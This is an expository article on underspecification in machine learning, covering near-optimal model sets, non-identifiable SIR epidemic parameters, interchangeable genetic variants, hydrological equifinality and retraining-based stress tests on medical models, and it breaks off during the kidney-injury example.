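# Underspecification in Machine Learning Models for Science and Engineering

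## What underspecification is and why it matters in science and engineering

A machine learning pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The *pipeline* is the whole procedure that produces a trained model: the data, the type of model, the training settings and the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in training). The developer gets one of these models, often determined by the seed, and the test score doesn't show which one. Alexander D'Amour and Katherine Heller of Google, with 38 colleagues, named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2022. Underspecification matters most when people use a model outside the conditions of its training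 data, which is very often why scientists and engineers want a model in the first place.

### How developers train and check a model

Take a model that predicts the flow through a pipe junction from the positions of two valves. Each past record pairs an input x (the valve positions) with an outcome y (the flow). The developer first picks a *function class* F, the set of all functions that the chosen type of model can express: every straight-line formula, say, or every setting of the weights in a neural network of a given size. A *loss* ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true value is y. For quantities it is commonly the squared difference, and for yes-or-no answers it is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. The developer wants a function with a low *expected risk*,

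R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which is the average loss over all the cases that the source of the data could ever supply. Nobody has all those cases, so training searches F for a function with a low average loss on the records at hand.

A flexible enough function can do that by memorising the records. Developers therefore use a *held-out test*, in which they set aside a random portion of the data before training and score the finished model on it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the score is a valid estimate of the expected risk: the held-out cases had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough of them.

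Under those conditions the test carries a mathematical guarantee. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where R̂(f) is the average loss on n held-out cases. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives this bound as one member of a larger family. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin comes to about 1.2 percentage points. The size of the model and the oddity of its inner workings do not enter. To prove nearly the same bound, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) simply treats the trained network as a fixed function and its errors on the held-out cases as independent draws.

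Developers can weaken the guarantee by repeatedly reusing the same held-out cases. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describes an analyst who scores k random guessers on n held-out cases, keeps the ones that beat a coin toss, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote's error on those cases falls below one half by order √(k/n), although the vote is no better than chance on new cases. This is a worst case, and Hardt and Recht remark that popular benchmarks would quickly become useless if practice were that bad.

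Even an untouched held-out set supports only a claim about a model's average performance on one distribution. Any broader claim needs additional assumptions. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's example, a policymaker can choose a forecasting model by its rank on WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts, only if the scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.

### The near-optimal set

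The formal definition of underspecification starts from the models that the held-out test cannot usefully separate. Let R_min be the lowest expected risk in the class and ε a small tolerance. The *near-optimal set* is

F∗ = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }.

A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many members of F∗ and those members differ in ways that matter when they are used. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many exact solutions and no basis for preferring one over another.

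The valves make the comparison literal. Suppose that in every record the control system moved both valves together, so that x1 = x2. Suppose also that the second pipe has a blockage and the true flow is y = x1. The developer fits y = a·x1 + b·x2. Every record then imposes the same single condition, a + b = 1, and the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2) all satisfy it. Each has zero error on the training data and zero error on any held-out data from the same plant, and a million more records of the same kind would change nothing. Substituting a = 1 − b gives the error in general:

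(a·x1 + b·x2) − x1 = b·(x2 − x1).

The error is zero as long as the valves move together. If an operator closes the first valve and leaves the second fully open (x1 = 0, x2 = 1), the true flow is 0, and the four models predict 0, 1, ½ and −2. A single training record with the valves at different settings would have been enough to identify the correct model.

The same problem occurs when the inputs are only nearly equal. If the positions typically differ by 0.01 in the training data, a model with coefficient b has an extra mean squared error of 0.0001·b². A tolerance of 0.0001 allows any b from −1 to 1. A model with a typical held-out error of 0.01 can therefore be wrong by 1, a hundred times as much, when the valve positions move further apart.

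When x1 = x2, the data determine only the sum a + b, so which model training produces depends on the random seed that sets the starting coefficients. Gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps that reduce the loss) changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so a − b keeps its starting value.

In practice, statistical noise often sets the tolerance, which can be wide. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined sets of medical-imaging models that a statistical test could not distinguish at the 95 per cent level. Within a set, accuracy on the finite validation and test data differed by up to 16 per cent, with the largest difference in a network for breast ultrasound. Validation scores were a poor guide to test scores, so choosing the model with the top validation score was effectively arbitrary.

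High accuracy limits how much two models can disagree on the data used to measure that accuracy. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong about it, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses this reasoning to show that if the best model has error rate R̂, a model whose error rate is at most ε higher can conflict with it on at most 2R̂ + ε of the cases. If the best model errs on 2 per cent of cases and the tolerance is 1 point, the limit is 5 per cent. Harder problems allow more disagreement because the error rates are higher. In a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best that gave conflicting predictions for over 17 per cent of people. The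 limit does not carry over to data from a different source, because the error rates there are unknown.

### Failures that resemble it

The held-out test is meant to catch overfitting. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training records, so it scores well on those records and worse on new ones from the same plant. The valve model with b = 1 is not overfitted, since its predictions are also perfect on new records from that plant.

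*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the valve case, the shift occurs when someone moves the valves separately. This exposes an ambiguity that already existed, but the model with a = 1 and b = 0 remains accurate. A shift can also cause errors without underspecification. For example, if a technician replaces a sensor with one that reads in different units, even the correct model fails.

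*Misspecification* means that no function in F has the right form for the system. If the flow grew with the square of the valve opening, every choice of a and b would be wrong, including the best-fitting one. Under pure underspecification, the class contains the right function, but nothing in the pipeline ensures that it returns that function. A pipeline can have both problems at once.

A *structural failure* occurs when the best-scoring model must rely on a misleading feature. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of skin lesion photographs, in which clinicians have marked suspicious lesions with surgical ink. The ink predicts cancer equally well in the training and held-out images, so a model that ignored it would score worse, and a developer who picks the model with the best score will pick one that relies on the ink.

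A developer can distinguish structural failure from underspecification by training several copies of a model, changing only the random seed, and evaluating them on cases the held-out test does not cover, such as lesions without ink. Structural failure makes all the copies perform similarly badly on these cases, whereas underspecification makes their performance vary even though their held-out scores are nearly equal. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation in image, language and medical models.

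Divergence is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but agreement does not rule it out. If the developer starts every run of the valve model with both coefficients close to zero, every run ends near a = b = ½, and the copies agree on a wrong answer even though the right one fits just as well. Changing only the seed would not reveal this. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes more generally that nobody can normally compute the exact near-optimal set of a neural network, and that a collection of retrained models contains only those the chosen training procedures can reach.

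### The older relatives of the idea

Statisticians knew of the phenomenon long before 2020. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called it the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Many authors therefore call the near-optimal set a Rashomon set. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from new random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, acknowledges noticing only after the large Google study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

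Marx and colleagues use the term *predictive multiplicity* for the narrower case in which competing models make conflicting predictions for the same individuals.

*Non-identifiability* is older still and comes from the study of models with a known form. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if distinct values of it cannot produce identical outputs, even with perfect, noise-free measurements. In the valve data, only the sum a + b is identifiable in this sense. Underspecification, however, concerns a model's behaviour rather than its parameters. Swapping two internal units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions, so this kind of non-identifiability is harmless.

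D'Amour reports that underspecification worsened over the previous decade even as models became more accurate. In principle, a model that reproduces nature's outputs more closely should have less freedom in how it does so. But the gains in accuracy came from searching ever larger function classes, which contain many more ways to predict well on a test set.

### Why science and engineering are exposed

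If a model will only be used on cases like those in its held-out set, underspecification does little harm to its average performance, because any member of F∗ is, by definition, about as good as the best. Underspecification becomes a problem when people want more than good average performance on such cases. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe it as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. This gap tends to be wide in science and engineering.

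Extrapolation is the clearest case. Engineers gather data over the operating range they can test, then need predictions beyond it. The disagreement between two valve models grows in proportion to x2 − x1, so it has no upper limit.

Closing one valve is also an intervention, and records of normal operation show only which things occur together. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that agree on everything observed but may differ when someone intervenes in the system. It formalises the smallest test that distinguishes two such models. For the valves, that test is one record in which they are in different positions.

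Rare events barely affect held-out accuracy, even when they are serious. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases will appear about once in a held-out set of 10,000. A classifier that misses every such fault loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, while the sampling margin on a set of that size is 1.2 points. The near-optimal set can therefore contain both models that always catch the fault and models that never do, even if the engineers built the model to catch that fault.

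Underspecification also matters in long simulations. In a *rollout*, the user feeds a model's outputs back in as its next inputs over many steps. Suppose one model multiplies a quantity by 1.00 at each step and another by 1.01. If the measurements scatter by 5 per cent, using the wrong factor raises the typical one-step error by only about a fiftieth. After 100 steps, however, the first model's prediction is unchanged and the second's is 2.7 times its starting value. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) finds the same kind of divergence in trained forecasting models. It compares models with similar validation error on separate test data and finds that equally accurate models give different trajectories.

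Scientists also use models as instruments, converting raw sensor signals into quantities they treat as measurements. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer air temperature from chemical sensors. Both models used humidity readings, and each also used some gas sensors that the other did not. On data from a later period, the models had comparable error, calibration and robustness to input noise. Yet the gap between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature. Two physical thermometers that disagreed in this way would not be considered interchangeable. Because Žliobaitė chose the sensor subsets for the demonstration, the result shows that models with similar scores can disagree in this way, but not how often they do.

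Žliobaitė also separates two possible sources of such disagreement, which call for different remedies. The observations may not determine the quantity at all, in which case more of the same data will not help. Or they may determine it in principle, as they do for the temperature here, but the training procedure still leaves open several ways of computing it.

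## How equally accurate models come to disagree

The valve formulas agreed on every record because the records determined only the sum a + b. Models in real use are underspecified for less obvious reasons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* examines an epidemic model whose two parameters offset each other, a genetic score whose inputs can substitute for one another, and a neural network with more weights than data points. All three are simple enough that we can see exactly what the data do not determine.

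### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The SIR model, which dates from the early twentieth century, divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. With s, i and r for their shares of the population, the equations are

ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − i/D

dr/dt = i/D.

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Their product, R0 = βD, is the basic reproduction number, which is how many people one case infects over the whole illness when nobody is immune.

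Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·i, which gives i(t) ≈ i(0)·e^((β − 1/D)t).

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early counts of infected people can be used to estimate this difference, but they give almost no other information about β and D. If the growth rate is 0.1 a day, infections double about every seven days. A disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 grows at this rate (0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1), and so does one with β = 0.6 and D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1). But R0 is 2 for the first disease and 1.2 for the second.

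That difference decides how bad the epidemic gets. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s), and integrating from the start of the outbreak gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0. Infections stop rising when s has fallen to 1/R0. Putting that value into the formula gives the largest share of the population infected at any one time:

i_max = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

The peak is about 15 per cent for R0 = 2 and about 1.5 per cent for R0 = 1.2. In a city of a million, a hospital planner would have to prepare for either 153,000 simultaneous infections or 15,000. The vaccination target also differs, because an outbreak cannot grow once s is below 1/R0. This requires immunity in half the population for R0 = 2 and in a sixth for R0 = 1.2.

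D'Amour and colleagues simulated this forecasting problem. They generated an outbreak from the SIR equations, so the model had exactly the right form, and then used gradient descent to estimate β and D from the early infections alone. Parameter pairs that fitted those infections equally well forecast peaks of very different heights. The initial value of D in training, D0, determined which forecast the model produced.

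This happens because, early in an epidemic, the loss depends on the parameters only through g = β − 1/D. A small change in β changes g by the same amount, whereas a small change in D changes g by only 1/D² times as much. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss, so at D = 10 it moves β a hundred times as far as D, and D stays close to the value the developer chose. With a growth rate of 0.1, a developer who starts at D = 10 forecasts the 15 per cent peak, and one who starts near D = 2 forecasts the 1.5 per cent peak.

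When the fit is repeated from many random starting values, the spread of the forecasts mostly reproduces the spread of the starting values, so it is a poor measure of the uncertainty. When D'Amour and colleagues drew the starting value D0 from a different distribution, they got a different distribution of forecasts from the same data.

### What later and better counts add

In principle, later data can distinguish the two epidemics, because growth slows as the number of susceptible people shrinks, and it slows sooner in the second. When a share i of the population has the disease, the share that has caught it so far is about βi/g, which is 2i in the first epidemic and 6i in the second. Putting s = 1 − 2i and s = 1 − 6i into the second SIR equation gives growth rates of 0.1 − 0.4i and 0.1 − 3.6i. When one person in 10,000 has the disease, those rates are 0.09996 and 0.09964 a day, and real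 case counts are far too noisy to show the difference.

So β and D are structurally identifiable, because perfect counts would determine them, but they are not *practically identifiable*, because noisy counts fit many different pairs of values about equally well. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, measured how widely the estimates can vary by simulating outbreaks in a population of 10 million. They write γ for 1/D and set β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, so that R0 = 3, roughly matching New York City before its lockdown of March 2020. They added random noise to the daily number of new infections, estimated the parameters, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimates fell close to a line on which β − γ is constant. The fitted R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, which by the formula above means a peak anywhere from 13 to 48 per cent of the population.

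The data in these fits ran until over half the population had caught the disease, so the problem was not simply a short record. The noise was considerable, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day throughout, a level chosen for illustration. That is modest compared with the nearly 300,000 daily infections at the peak of such an outbreak, but it exceeds the daily infections in the early weeks.

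Melikechi and colleagues also derive how slowly the evidence accumulates. Suppose the parameters change by a total distance ε in the plane of β and γ. Until about 80 per cent of the way to the peak, the smallest effect such a change can have on the epidemic's course is approximately

ε / (δ√2) · (e^(δt) − 1) · i(0), where δ = β − γ.

Raising or lowering both rates together has this smallest effect. In the example, raising both by 0.05 reduces R0 from 3 to about 2.2. The effect is about 100 people in 10 million after 40 days, and about 26,000 after 80 days. The observations that would distinguish a bad epidemic from a worse one therefore arrive late, when much of the time to act on a forecast has passed.

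Even a complete record of an outbreak can fail to determine a model's parameters. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2024), in *Ambiguity in the use of SIR models to fit epidemic incidence data*, count a solution as a good fit if it reproduces an outbreak's total number of cases, its mean time and its standard deviation. Their model has four parameters to estimate, and they prove that a range of values fits about equally well. Matching every daily count would be a stricter test, but it would depend on each count being reliable.

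Under-reporting can make two models fit the case data exactly equally well, however much data is collected. Health services detect only a fraction φ of infections, so the case counts follow φ·β·s·i instead of β·s·i. Suppose one model has β = 0.2, φ = 0.1 and a population with no immunity, while a second has β = 0.4, φ = 0.2 and half the population immune at the start. In the second model, both s and i are half as large at every moment, so the reported cases are 0.2 × 0.4 × ½ × ½ = 0.02 times the original s·i, as in the first model. The curves of reported cases are identical throughout, although the second outbreak infects half as many people.

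Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026) show in *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance* that, in general, detected cases fix the ratio β/φ but neither value by itself. A single antibody survey can distinguish between the possible pairs of values because it measures how many people are still susceptible. In the example above, a survey at the start would find antibodies in almost nobody or in half the population, depending on which model was right. In their simulations, one survey greatly narrowed the estimates, even with 40 per cent noise in the case counts and 10 per cent in the survey. They estimate that testing 1,000 people would cost about $69,000. When they made the survey understate past infection by 10 to 30 per cent, however, the estimates moved away from the true values.

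Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the user wants to know. Case counts alone can show whether an outbreak is growing or shrinking, even when they cannot show how many people it has infected. This is because growth depends on the effective reproduction number (the number of people each case infects at the current level of immunity), which is βs/γ, and doubling β while halving s leaves it unchanged.

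Independent data on β and D can also help break the tie between them in the early outbreak, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. Doctors can follow individual patients to estimate how long they stay infectious, and surveys of daily contacts can help estimate the transmission rate. Since β = g + 1/D, the reproduction number is R0 = 1 + gD. With g = 0.1 and an infectious period known to lie between 5 and 8 days, R0 must lie between 1.5 and 1.8 and the peak between 6 and 12 per cent. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than 1.5 to 15 per cent, and it came from clinical observation without any further case counts.

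### Interchangeable genetic variants

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. It is a linear model, like the valve formula, and has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together. If one variant affects the trait, its neighbours predict the trait almost as well without affecting it. Geneticists commonly sort such variants into clusters and include one variant from each cluster in the score.

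D'Amour and colleagues tested how much it matters which variant is chosen to represent each cluster. Using the UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers, they predicted intraocular pressure (the fluid pressure inside the eye) from 4,054 variants in 129 clusters. They built 1,000 predictors, one with the representatives chosen by PLINK, a standard genetics program, and 999 with representatives drawn at random. If every cluster had the average 31 variants, there would be more than 10^190 possible predictors.

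The predictors scored almost equally well on held-out data from British participants, with the one based on PLINK's choice slightly ahead. Their scores spread much more widely on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", and the one based on PLINK's choice did no better than the rest. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The British scores were therefore almost no help in choosing a predictor for non-British participants.

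Two predictors with equal error in one population can have very different errors in another, as a calculation with one cluster of genetic variants shows. Suppose one variant affects the trait and two neighbours each have a correlation of 0.95 with it in the training population, with all three scaled to have variance 1. The best prediction of the first variant from either neighbour is 0.95 times that neighbour, with a mean squared error of 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10. These correlations can change in populations with different ancestry, because their patterns of inheritance differ. Suppose that in another population the correlation is 0.9 for the first neighbour and 0.3 for the second. The error of a predictor with coefficient 0.95 is then 1 − 2(0.95)ρ + 0.95², where ρ is the new correlation. This is 0.19 for the first neighbour and 1.33 for the second, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring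 genetics and always predicting the average.

The researchers deliberately varied the representative variants. An ordinary pipeline would apply PLINK's rule and select the same variants each time, so retraining it with new random seeds would reveal none of this spread. The fixed rule makes the result repeatable but is no reason to expect the result to transfer.

Adding more British volunteers would help only slowly. When two inputs have correlation ρ, estimating their separate effects to a given precision takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much data as if they were uncorrelated. For ρ = 0.99 that is about fifty times as many people, and for two variants that always occur together no sample is large enough. Researchers can separate the effects with far fewer people by studying a population in which the two variants often occur apart. They can also use laboratory evidence about which variant has a biological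 effect, which requires no more prediction data.

### Two random draws of one network

In the epidemic and genetic examples, somebody could list the competing explanations in advance. A neural network usually offers no such list. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also analysed a *random feature model*, a network with one hidden layer that is simple enough for exact mathematics. Its prediction is

f(x) = τ·σ(Wx),

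where x is a list of d input numbers, W is a table of random weights, σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry of Wx, and τ is a list of output weights. Training leaves W as the random seed set it and adjusts only τ. When the network has more output weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of τ fit every example exactly, and the pipeline takes the one with the smallest overall size.

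The analysis lets the number of inputs, hidden units and training examples all grow large in fixed proportions. In that limit, the held-out error converges to the same value for practically every draw of W, so two networks with different seeds score the same. The researchers then looked for the small shift of the inputs that would most increase the error of a network with one particular draw of W. That shift roughly tripled the network's error but left a network with an independent draw of W almost unaffected.

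A linear stand-in for the two networks shows how this can happen. Let the true outcome be θ·x, and let the trained networks compute (θ + v₁)·x and (θ + v₂)·x, where the errors v₁ and v₂ have the same length but point in unrelated directions. If the inputs have 100 independent components with mean 0 and variance 1, both networks have mean squared error |v|². Now add a fixed vector s to every input. The first network's error becomes

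|v₁|² + (v₁·s)².

If s has length √2 and points along v₁, the second term is 2|v₁|² and the first network's error triples, even though the shift is small compared with the inputs, whose typical length is 10. For the second network, s is one direction out of 100, so (v₂·s)² is typically |v₂|² × 2/100 and the error rises by about 2 per cent.

More input dimensions sharpen the contrast, because two unrelated directions are then even closer to perpendicular. Enlarging the whole problem in proportion does not remove the effect, since the analysis already describes very large networks and datasets in fixed proportions. But adding training examples while keeping the network the same size can shrink the errors v₁ and v₂, which reduces the harm from any given shift.

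The result proves that a harmful shift exists, but that shift was designed with full knowledge of the first network. A shift that arises naturally may be unrelated to both networks and harm neither of them much. The second network is also no more robust than the first, since an equally harmful shift exists for it too. The proof does show that equal held-out error doesn't imply equal behaviour on shifted inputs, even for two networks that differ only in their random weights. Experiments on trained deep networks are needed to find out how often ordinary shifts expose such differences.

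### Equifinality and partial identification

Hydrologists encountered this problem decades before machine learning researchers named it. A model that predicts a river's flow from rainfall may need soil and vegetation parameters for hundreds of patches of land, but the modeller can often check its predictions only against the flow at the outlet. Many combinations of parameters reproduce that flow about equally well. The hydrologist Keith Beven called this *equifinality*, a term geomorphologists already used for similar landforms that arise from different processes. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) argues that modellers should keep all the acceptable models and use them together instead of searching for the single best one.

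In 1992, Beven and Andrew Binley introduced a method for this called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE). The modeller draws many sets of parameters at random from feasible ranges, runs the model with each, and rejects those whose output is unacceptably far from the observations. The remaining models all contribute to the forecast, and those that performed better in the past get more weight. The forecast is a range, and its width reflects disagreements between models that using only the best one would hide.

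Not everyone accepted this response. A group at the University of Arizona found the same multiplicity in its own experiments but began developing better methods of finding the optimum. Statisticians objected that GLUE uses subjective measures of fit and lacks a formal model of the errors. Beven concedes that the limit of acceptability is hard to set objectively; one early study, for example, declared the top 30 per cent of its models acceptable.

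But the formal alternative also rests on a strong assumption, that the equations and the error model are correct. For independent, normally distributed errors, a model's likelihood is roughly inversely proportional to its error variance raised to the power T/2, where T is the number of time steps. With 1,000 time steps, a model whose error variance is 1 per cent higher than the best has a likelihood about 145 times lower, which would justify discarding it if the assumption held. In a real river catchment, the equations and the error model are both wrong and the rainfall data contain errors too, so a 1 per cent difference is very weak evidence about which model describes the catchment better. The same applies when choosing the tolerance for a near-optimal set, because a statistically decisive difference in held-out error may not matter.

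In *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?*, Beven (2001) argues that better equations would not solve the problem, because even a perfect model would need parameter values for each particular place, and nobody can measure the soil and rock everywhere beneath a hillside. The SIR simulations support this in a much simpler setting, where the equations were exactly right but the early data still did not determine the parameters. Beven allows an exception for real-time flood forecasting, where each new observation corrects the forecast. A single optimised model can be enough there, because the aim is an accurate forecast and not a realistic account of the catchment.

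Economists call two models *observationally equivalent* if they imply exactly the same distribution of observable data. The valve formulas are equivalent in this sense as long as the valves move together, and so are the two accounts of under-reported cases. The early epidemics and most of the interchangeable variants are only nearly equivalent. A larger sample can eventually separate nearly equivalent models, but separating exactly equivalent ones requires a different kind of observation.

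*Partial identification* means reporting every answer the data allow when they allow more than one. Suppose 80 per cent of the people in a survey respond and half of those say yes. The other 20 per cent might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share of yes answers lies between 40 and 60 per cent. Surveying a million more people with the same response rate would make the two limits more precise but leave them 20 points apart. Persuading some of the non-respondents to answer would bring the limits closer together. The peak of 6 to 12 per cent in the epidemic example is a similar range, and it would narrow if doctors measured the infectious period more precisely.

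New kinds of data help much more in some cases than in others. Beven describes a 1968 study in which the geophysicist Frank Press tested five million randomly generated models of the Earth's interior. Press required each model to match 97 of the planet's natural vibration periods, the travel times of two kinds of seismic wave, and the Earth's mass and moment of inertia. Six models passed, and Press discarded three of them as physically implausible. The standard model of the time failed. The tests ruled out nearly all the models because they constrained the same interior in several different ways.

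Competing river models have been harder to narrow down. Beven reports that measurements from many points within a catchment have, "disappointingly", not helped much, although hydrologists had hoped they would eliminate most of the models. One reason is that a local measurement may require a local parameter value, so each new observation can add a new unknown. A probe that samples a few centimetres of soil also measures something different from the average over a grid square several metres wide, even though both are called soil moisture.

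Borrowing parameter values from other studies has a similar weakness. Beven warns that how well a value works usually depends on the other values it is combined with, so a set assembled from separate studies may fit poorly even if each value was the best one in its own study. The infectious period in the epidemic example is safer to borrow, because doctors can observe it directly in patients with the same disease. A soil parameter estimated by fitting an earlier model to a different river may also carry over that model's errors.

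## Retraining a model and comparing the copies under stress tests

A hydrologist can draw thousands of parameter sets at random and keep the ones that reproduce a river's flow. But for a neural network with millions of weights, practically every random draw gives useless predictions, so D'Amour and colleagues find near-optimal models by running the training pipeline repeatedly.

### The retraining protocol

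The procedure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* has four steps:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only the random seed or a minor component.
2. Score every copy on the same held-out data and confirm that the scores are nearly equal.
3. Put every copy through one or more *stress tests*, which check stated requirements that the held-out test does not check.
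4. Examine the spread of the stress-test scores: whether it is large, whether the held-out scores predict it, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the copies.

If the stress test and the held-out test use the same scale, the natural way to judge whether the spread of stress-test scores is large is to compare it with the spread of held-out scores. Otherwise, D'Amour and colleagues compare it with an outside benchmark, such as the gap between models of different designs.

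If the copies with slightly higher held-out scores also did better on the stress test, a developer could pick the top scorer, and the tolerance for "nearly equal" would have been too generous. D'Amour and colleagues check this with a rank correlation between the two sets of scores when they have enough copies. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 with ten copies, or about 0.28 with fifty, before a standard test can distinguish it from zero.

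Some of the spread between copies is luck, especially on small test sets. Suppose two copies are equally accurate in the long run, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of cases. On n cases, the gap between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of √(d/n). If d is 10 per cent, the standard deviation is half a percentage point on 4,000 cases and 3 points on 109. Differences between copies are evidence of underspecification only if they exceed what luck would produce on a test set of that size.

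### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test starts from an explicit, falsifiable statement of how the model should behave. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test.

A *stratified test* divides the held-out data into groups by a feature such as age or skin type and scores the model on each group separately. The model must usually perform similarly across the groups.

A *shifted test* measures average performance on data from a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution in a chosen way. The tester can apply a transformation T to each input and keep the label, for example by blurring photographs, or collect new data with a different instrument.

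In a *contrastive test*, the tester changes one aspect of an individual input and checks whether the output responds as it should. If the output should stay the same, any difference is a fault.

The four valve formulas, all perfect on the original records, show how these tests differ. A stratified test that splits those records by time of day leaves every formula perfect in every group, because it only regroups the same data. A shifted test on records from a plant where operators set the valves separately would give the formulas different average errors. For a contrastive test, an engineer could take one record and raise only the second valve's position by 0.1. The true flow stays the same because the second pipe is blocked, but the prediction changes by 0.1·b, which reveals b. This test requires no new flow measurements, but the engineer has to know about the blockage.

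Because they work case by case, contrastive tests can also reveal predictive multiplicity that average scores hide.

### Retinal photographs from an unfamiliar camera

The first medical experiment used a model that examines photographs of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. Such models could help most where doctors are scarce, but clinics there may use cameras that the developers did not have. D'Amour and colleagues took a network already trained on everyday photographs and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on retinal images from the United States and India. They did this ten times, changing only the random initialisation for fine-tuning.

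The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Across the ten copies of the model, AUC varied more on the fifth camera type than on the standard test set, and more than on most of the four training camera types individually.

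There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it would be about 3.6 times as large in the smaller set. To check whether sample size could explain the result, D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations, using standard errors obtained by leaving out parts of the data in turn. The difference gave z = 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007. This is fairly strong evidence that sample size doesn't explain the result, but it is not conclusive, because a smaller test set increases the expected spread as well as the uncertainty about it.

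Some of the models also differed in *calibration*. When a model is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the images to which it gives a 30 per cent chance of disease do show disease. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different curves on the fifth. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed risk could therefore refer quite different numbers of people depending on which of the two models it used.

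### Skin conditions in people with different skin types

The evidence from dermatology is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from clinical photographs, again varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. They then grouped the test images by the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its colour and its response to sunlight. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types, particularly II and IV, than overall.

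To see whether small groups could explain this, the researchers used a *permutation test*. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the images, making each "type" a random group of the same size, and recalculated how much accuracy on each group varied between copies. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much variation as the real grouping.

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Test images | p-value |
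|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, but four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11 per cent of the time even if skin type made no difference. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they are best read as a reason to test type IV again with more images. The type V result does not rule out a smaller difference between the copies, because 109 images are enough to detect only a large one.

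### Kidney injury and the timing of blood tests

The third medical model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among hospital patients. Every six hours it estimates the risk that a patient will develop the condition within the next 48 hours. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, five with each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next.

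Their scores ranged from 34.59 to 36.61 on normalised PRAUC. This measure combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that trigger an alarm) across all alarm thresholds, and adjusts for how common the condition is.

Hospital records contain information about the staff's routines as well as the patient's body. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from changes in the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning, as part of a broad routine panel of tests. Patients who need closer monitoring may have extra samples taken at other hours, often with a smaller panel. The hour of a test and the other tests ordered with it can therefore indicate that the staff are worried, whatever the results. A model that relies on these patterns may fail in a hospital with different routines, or in the same hospital after its routines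 change.

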